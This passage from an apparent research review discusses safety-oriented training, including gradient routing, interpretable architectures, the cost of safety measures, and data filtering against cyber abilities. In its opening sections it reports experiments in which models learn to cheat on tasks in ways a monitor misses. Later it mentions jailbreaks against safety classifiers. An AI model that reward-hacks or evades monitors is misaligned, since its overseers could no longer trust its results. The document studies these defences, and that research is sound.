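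This doesn't necessarily show that the second adapter absorbed undetected cheating. The complete model had already found an easy way to win, so it was under little pressure to find others, and the hidden kinds of cheating never became common during training. Ward and colleagues call this pre-empting exploration. They also report only weak evidence for absorption in their experiments, and in some small tests they did not find the clear separation between parameters that Shilov and colleagues had seen.

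Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative to GRAFT. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then removes this instruction before people use the model. This worked as well as GRAFT when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for including words like "actually" or "indeed", but the monitor doesn't detect "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" consistently. GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected cheating to near zero across the six environments, though it often learned the real task less well than a model trained with a penalty.

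The result can depend on which kinds of cheating the monitor catches. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor caught "indeed" and missed three other words. When Ward and colleagues had it catch those three words and miss "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time even after the deletion. The method can also fail if cheating becomes too common. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every list, so training had no honest answers to reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better there.

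In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of recorded programming sessions, without reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. They then gave each model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never did, while one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. The two models found about the same number of correct solutions. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, and they note that a developer might want a model to obey such an instruction, for instance to test a grading system.

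### Entangled knowledge and untested conditions

Some knowledge may be impossible to confine. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. If a model needs the same facts for vaccines and for weapons, deleting them to remove the danger also harms its work on vaccines. Better routing might reduce both the harm and the remaining danger, but it can't separate two abilities that rely on the same fact. The 38% figure for medicine, chemistry and the environment in Shilov and colleagues' test gives some idea of the damage to neighbouring subjects.

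The experiments on knowledge mostly measure loss, because the models were too small to attempt dangerous tasks. A higher loss on biology text usually means less ability in biology. Shilov and colleagues checked that the increase came from many words being somewhat harder to predict rather than from a few extreme cases. But nobody has yet shown that deleting one of these modules would stop a capable model from helping with a weapon. GRAFT's evidence is more direct, because Ward and colleagues counted instances of cheating.

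All of these models are also small. The largest one trained from scratch has 5 billion parameters, while the leading open models have more than a trillion. Those leading models are mixtures of experts, and neither GRAM nor selective gradient masking has been tested on that design. Companies then train their models further to follow instructions and behave well, and the GRAM researchers don't know whether this would preserve the separation or weaken it. Even after a perfect deletion, a user could still paste the missing information into a prompt, as they could with a filtered model.

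Little of the evidence is independent. Alex Cloud co-wrote all four main papers, and several other researchers worked on more than one. Other groups have developed related methods, including one that uses sparse masks to isolate individual facts, but these are not replications. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, an independent experiment, tested replacing the labels with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a behaviour. This would help with kinds of cheating that nobody has labelled yet, but it worked only in unrealistic settings.

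## Networks trained so that their parts can be understood

GRAM and similar methods let a developer delete a module without understanding how it works. Other researchers have instead tried to train networks whose parts a person can describe. Their methods include attaching names to a network's internal numbers, removing most of its connections, and dividing it into separate clusters or very small experts.

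### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two steps. The first step turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classification in 2020. Training the model requires data labeled with both the concepts and the answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model identifies birds from two concepts. A photograph scores 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.1 for "hooked beak", and the weights for "robin" are 2 and −3. The total for "robin" is

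2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5

A person who sees that the breast is brown can set the first score to 0, which lowers the total to −0.3. The person can predict this effect before making the change.

But the scores may contain more than their names suggest. If the error in the final answer also trains the first step, the network might learn to score red breasts at 0.90 in gardens and 0.95 in forests, because the habitat helps identify the bird. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation would show exactly how much the "sports" score affected the output, but the label would mislead anyone who asked why. Neural module networks had a similar fault when "find" modules performed the task meant for "filter" modules, and *Explainable Neural Computation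 via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) warned that a network may not solve a problem the way its intuitive layout suggests.

Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the concept step on its own labels, so that the final error could not change it. A strict bottleneck also loses any useful information outside the list of concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this drawback as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the example, the network could not distinguish two species with the same breast and beak, and a language model would need a concept for almost everything people write about.

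### Language models with named concepts

The first attempts with language models were on narrower tasks. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers that were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurate. They also built a text generator with neurons for named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models of protein sequences with up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts. These models predicted sequences about as well as ordinary ones.

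Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, then trained a general language model called Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. They first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

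Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each concept's contribution to a token's raw score can be calculated exactly.

Suppose the named concepts contribute 2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1. Madsen and colleagues' measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts would give 7/8, or 87.5%, even though only a quarter of the score came from named concepts. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original vector. This bottleneck therefore blocks nothing, unlike a strict one. Training only discourages the model from relying on the remainder, by dropping it at random.

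To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replace the predicted concepts with the correct labels, especially early in training. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty covers only linear overlap.

Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress it lowered the scores of words about publishing but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore changed the method to lower scores only for words whose scores the concept would otherwise raise.

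Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary models and versions with concepts over a thousandfold range of compute. The versions with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The extra parts make up 4% of Steerling's parameters. On average, its benchmark scores were within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scaling runs are better evidence of how the concepts affect performance, because the open models differed from Steerling in many other ways. Neither comparison includes the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

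Steerling therefore shows exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score, but a concept's label may not cover everything the concept encodes, and the model doesn't show why the concept became active. The transformer that computes h is as hard to interpret as any other, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

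In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make that inner calculation readable. In an ordinary network, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a network with very few connections would be less able to mix concepts this way.

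After every step, the training procedure kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Gradients still reached the zeroed weights, so a weight could become nonzero again if it became useful. A mixture of experts, by contrast, has few weights that are zero.

The models learned to write Python code. To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could still do it. They fixed every other unit at its average activity, so it could not respond to the input, and counted the connections inside the circuit.

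The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. They were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
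3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
4. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This passes a demanding form of the reading test, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had observed.

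However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Some units had a single meaning within a task but other meanings elsewhere. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so tracing the circuit without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100,000 to train would cost $10 million to $100 million. Sparse models need more compute partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros badly and many neurons stop activating during training. The researchers could make the models both more capable and more readable by widening them, but had trouble keeping them readable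 beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues suggest reviving dead neurons, writing better software for sparse tables, and combining sparse weights with experts. These changes might make the networks more efficient, but they think networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested explanations of single weights, including in one of OpenAI's sparse models. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

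### Training networks to form clusters

A less drastic approach removes only the connections between groups of neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had found that simple networks could be trained to form clearer clusters with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, examined whether such clusters are easier to understand. Their measure of separation is

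C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If a layer has two weights of 3 within clusters and two weights of 1 between them, the squared weights sum to 18 within clusters and 20 overall, so C is 0.9. In an ordinary image network divided into two clusters, the highest C they found was about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. They then trained networks with four clusters, adding a term to the loss that rewarded a high C.

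On CIFAR-10, one cluster was enough to recognise trucks, and without that cluster the network failed to recognise them. But when Golechha and colleagues divided an ordinary network into four arbitrary groups, the groups specialised to a similar degree. In a small language model trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had clusters that specialised in a type of question, and the clustered version was less accurate.

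The clustered image network had smaller circuits. An automated search found that the circuits for each class had, on average, 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The 1,024 missing connections are too few to account for this directly in a network with 271,424 parameters, so training must have rearranged the rest of the network as well.

Smaller circuits leave less for a person to study, but Golechha and colleagues concluded that their clusters did not bring the expected interpretability benefits. The loss term can guarantee that two clusters hardly affect each other within a layer, but it doesn't give either cluster a function that a person could name, and later layers can still combine their outputs. The researchers suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

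### Mixtures with very small experts

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside the experts of standard mixture-of-experts models already have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons in dense models. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to go further by giving each layer 262,144 experts, so that each expert could have a single meaning.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet stores 512 halves of one kind and 512 of another. Pairing each half of one kind with each half of the other gives 512 × 512 experts. Park and colleagues compared Monet with standard dense models that had slightly fewer parameters and were also trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight tests for the better of two versions of Monet.

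| Parameters (standard / Monet) | Standard, no examples | Monet, no examples | Standard, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower in every comparison. It also doesn't save computation the way a mixture of experts usually does, because the layer computes all the expert halves for every token, including halves with a routing score of zero.

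Park and colleagues report that they could alter the model's knowledge of particular subjects and languages without harming its general performance. But their examples of single experts don't always fit their labels. One labelled "chemical compounds" responds to the symbols in SO₂ and HClO, but also to the "F" in "Formula F2", which seems to be a product, not a compound. The experts also aren't fully separable, because each is made of two halves and each half is shared by 512 experts. Deleting both halves of one expert would damage 1,022 others.

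Giving each expert a single meaning may not be enough to make the model readable. *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post about extending Monet's design, says that knowing when an expert is active is not the same as knowing what it computes. A commenter adds that features can mean something different in combination. One feature alone might mean "dog" and another "cat", while the two together mean "bird". Someone who read the features one at a time would miss the combined meaning.

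Another design, MoE-X, favours experts in which few neurons are active. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, 2025) reports that it performs comparably to dense models and predicts better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a low standard.

### Interpreting ordinary models after training

Researchers can also study an existing model that somebody else trained only for performance. This doesn't affect the model's accuracy or running cost. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, so they may find some they didn't expect.

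The disadvantage is that ordinary training does nothing to make the explanations correct. A simple classifier may find information in a model's activity that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful, but Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that different random starting points produce different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some tests. Guide Labs stands to benefit from this criticism, though Gao and colleagues describe related problems. One method they discuss explains behaviour with circuits of thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. Another works on commercial models but doesn't fully explain their attention layers.

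Park and colleagues measured how much such features can miss by replacing some of the internal activity of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's average score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% when they replaced the MLP outputs, and to 33.7% when they replaced the residual stream. A developer who only reads the features, without putting the reconstruction back into the model, avoids this loss, but the features still omit something the model needs.

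Gao and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which had four layers. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write the other type of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

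The researchers suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, to keep the compute manageable. The ordinary model would keep its speed and accuracy. But the explanation would be only as reliable as the bridges, which they have so far tested only on small models and simple tasks.

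## Whether safety modules face the same competitive pressure

The safety tax is the extra expense or lost performance that a safety measure imposes on a developer. OpenAI's sparse transformers increase compute at least a hundredfold, which no company is likely to accept for its main product. Removable modules impose a far smaller tax, but several earlier modular designs lost to jointly trained models by small margins, so a small tax doesn't guarantee that developers will use removable modules.

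### Why history might repeat

Suppose two companies have equal chips, data and staff, and only one of them uses safety modules. The other company has a slightly better model, so it wins more customers and uses the extra revenue to buy more chips for its next model. A company that expects this may leave the modules out, even if it would prefer that both companies used them.

Complexity may deter even a developer who would accept the lost performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Someone has to label the training text by subject. Each module needs its own optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Three new settings control which text each training batch contains, which modules run and which parameters are updated.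 The researchers had trouble with such settings at 5 billion parameters, and a company training a trillion-parameter model can't afford many attempts.

Safety modules also compete with simpler safety measures. A company that runs its own model can screen requests with classifiers that add about 1% to its compute, and it can attach them after training. Even companies that take safety seriously might therefore never use modules.

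### From lost compute to lost time

One way to judge a safety tax is to ask how long a developer would need to make up for it. If a measure multiplies the compute needed for a given performance by c, and training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

delay = ln c / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, so a developer would need 1/0.94, or 1.064, times as much compute to learn the same amount. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by that factor in ln(1.064) / ln(5) = 0.062 / 1.609 = 0.038 years, so the delay would be 14 days.

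The table also gives delays for two larger losses. The first is a factor of about five, which is what the earlier form of gradient routing lost. A developer with a fixed budget would lose the same on each model if it trained five filtered versions instead of one. The second is a factor of 100, the low estimate of the loss for sparse transformers.

| Compute needed for the same performance | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 9.4 times a year |
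|---|---|---|---|
| 1.064 times (a 6% loss) | 25 days | 14 days | 10 days |
| 5 times | 21 months | 1 year | 9 months |
| 100 times | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |

The slowest rate is Epoch AI's figure for growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The fastest rate includes gains from better data and model designs as well as more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated that between 2019 and 2025 better data made small training runs 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made them 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.88 a year. Multiplying that by the fivefold annual growth in compute gives the fastest rate, a factor of 9.4 a year.

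All these figures hold only if the loss measured on a model with 254 million parameters would be the same on one thousands of times larger, which nobody has checked, and if the developer can't buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Another 6.4% would cost about $640 million a quarter if all of that bill went on training, but the real figure would be lower because some of it pays for answering users' requests.

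Recent progress may not fit any of the three rates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better methods caused this, a developer could make up for a 6% disadvantage in under 10 days, but each day of delay would also leave it further behind.

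Whether two weeks matters depends on how close the competition is. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. A closed developer with a 93-day lead could accept the 6% tax and still be about 79 days ahead. After a fivefold loss, it would be about nine months behind Kimi.

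Compute grows fivefold a year, so in 93 days it grows by a factor of 5^(93/365), or 1.5. The leading closed developer could therefore use 50% more compute for the same performance and still match the best open model. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, which would allow a factor of 1.7. The true lead may be longer, because companies can have stronger unreleased models.

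Other closed developers are closer rivals. In benchmark results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, although Fable led on the other tests where both have scores. A two-week delay could determine which company is ahead on a particular day, but it is about a fifth of the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks apart.

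A constant tax also causes a constant delay, because the developer loses the same 6% on every model and the losses don't accumulate. The delay would grow only if being behind slowed the developer's later work, for example by reducing its revenue or leaving it with AI systems that were less helpful for research. In that case, the first company's decision to skip a tax could hurt its rivals more than the table suggests.

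### Accuracy, labels and the reasons earlier designs lost

Most earlier modular networks had to win on accuracy or cost because they offered developers little else. Developers had little reason to use a module network that answered fewer questions correctly than FiLM. But a safety module can lower accuracy slightly and still be worth having if it lets a company sell a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

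The best-supported explanation for why earlier modular networks lost is that training rarely found a good division of labour. This problem doesn't apply to GRAM or selective gradient masking, because they use labels to divide the work. GRAM also doesn't choose modules separately for each token, so it avoids much of the communication between chips that a mixture of experts needs.

Dividing a network by labels requires someone to decide where virology ends and medicine begins, and some facts belong to both. Such a division is also hand-designed, and earlier networks with hand-designed divisions often lost their advantage as models grew. Removal has so far improved with size, since both GRAM and filtering removed restricted subjects more completely in larger models. But DEMix, which also relied on labels, removed domains cleanly and still lost its lead in accuracy.

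The loss in performance may also grow with the amount of text a developer restricts. In an experiment with children's stories, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* treated a fifth of the data as restricted and divided it among 4 to 20 modules. The compute ratio on general text was about 0.88, and the number of modules made little difference. If compute grows fivefold a year, that loss equals 29 days of growth. In the more realistic experiments, the dangerous subjects made up only about 1% of the text, and performance on general text stayed closer to that of an ordinary model.

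### Data filtering and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers already filter pretraining data for safety, despite the added burden on training. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the frontier developers that do this. OpenAI's model card for its open-weight GPT-OSS models describes filtering out hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering is simpler than a safety module because it changes only the data, not the architecture or the training program. A company can also use the same filter for many models.

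Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot tested the resulting model's ability to find and exploit flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models.

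| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's model came second to DeepSeek's on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. Moonshot therefore gave up a lead over a direct rival for safety, although few ordinary customers choose a model for its ability to attack software.

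Filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, which was 57.2 percentage points for the unfiltered version and 47.7 for the released version. One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program requires many of the same skills as fixing it. Another may be that K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot AI explains, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If the filter applied only to the later training, it didn't remove what K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

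K3.1 Pro seems to have kept its general coding ability despite the filter. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But those are other companies' models, so measuring how much the filter reduced coding ability would require a comparison with the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot had to train a second version of the model to make its comparison. A company that wanted to keep the unfiltered version for vetted security researchers would also have to train two versions, and then run both. GRAM is meant to avoid this duplication.

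### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic already sells one model with different sets of permitted abilities, but it uses classifiers to do this. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

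The safeguards for Anthropic's Fable 5 are outside the model. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic can lift the safeguards one subject at a time. Cyber defenders received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. GRAM creates similar profiles by switching modules on and off, but Anthropic needed no special training method to offer these combinations.

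For most users, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The safeguards affected biologists more at first, because Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic chose these safeguards to release the model sooner, and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal.

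The Fable launch is good evidence that the commercial benefits of safety measures can outweigh their drawbacks. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released a model of this class only to a limited group of organisations because of the risk of misuse. The classifiers allowed it to sell a similar model to everyone. A two-week delay or a slightly lower benchmark score matters little compared with that restriction.

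But the launch also weakens the commercial case for modules, since classifiers achieved the same thing without retraining the model. Modules would need a further advantage, which could be stronger protection, because a clever prompt may get past a classifier but can't bring back parameters that the developer has removed. Testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in general, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

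Another possible advantage is privacy, because a model without the dangerous knowledge might need less monitoring, though it could still help with other kinds of misuse. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and some businesses may not accept this retention. It is developing a system that would do this monitoring on data stored by the customer.

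### Laws, liability and common limits

Regulation could give companies a reason to use safety modules even if it doesn't mention them. Companies that voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code's examples include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A removable module could qualify, but so could the simpler measures that companies already use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets them choose the methods.

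Export controls give a more direct incentive. AsiaOne reports that China proposed a ban in October 2026 on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on tools that find software vulnerabilities. The United States had already placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to make the model unavailable temporarily, and restored access for a group of US organisations after the government gave approval. A developer who could delete the controlled ability might be able to keep selling the rest of the model, if the regulator accepted the deletion as sufficient.

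Liability might have a similar effect. A company sued over a cyberattack could argue that it had removed the relevant knowledge from its public model. Also, once a practical method of removal exists, a court might ask why a company hadn't used it. Either argument would make modules more attractive, but both are speculative.

Companies could also reduce the pressure by agreeing on limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies commit to common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, though he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

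Under such an agreement, a developer with a 6% tax would reach each limit about two weeks after its rivals, but they would still be stopped there. The tax would cost the developer money without leaving it behind. If developers had to improve monitoring before going further, one whose safety measure made its models easier to control might even move on first. This depends on companies keeping to the limits, and for now the idea is only a proposal.

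### Open weights

Modules have their clearest advantage over classifiers in open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers. Constantin points out that developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so they can't add better safeguards later. Refusals trained into the model are also weak protection. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in government tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

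A developer who used GRAM could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Switching the modules off would not be enough, because anyone with the full set of parameters could switch them back on in moments. In the experiments in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, raising a module's weight from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model.

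Restoring deleted knowledge takes data, compute and some skill. That would stop a casual user but perhaps not a well-funded group.

Filtering gives similar protection and is easier, so a company that only publishes open weights has little reason to choose modules. Modules make more sense for a company that wants both a restricted open model and a complete one for its own customers, or that can't label its data reliably. Moonshot may be close to the first case, since it publishes weights and also sells access to its models.

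The public benefits less from one developer's cuts if other developers don't make similar cuts. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did better on the hacking test than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and was already available when K3.1 Pro was released, so an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot's cuts still kept it from publishing something more dangerous than what was already available, but a rival can remove that benefit by releasing a stronger model without cuts.
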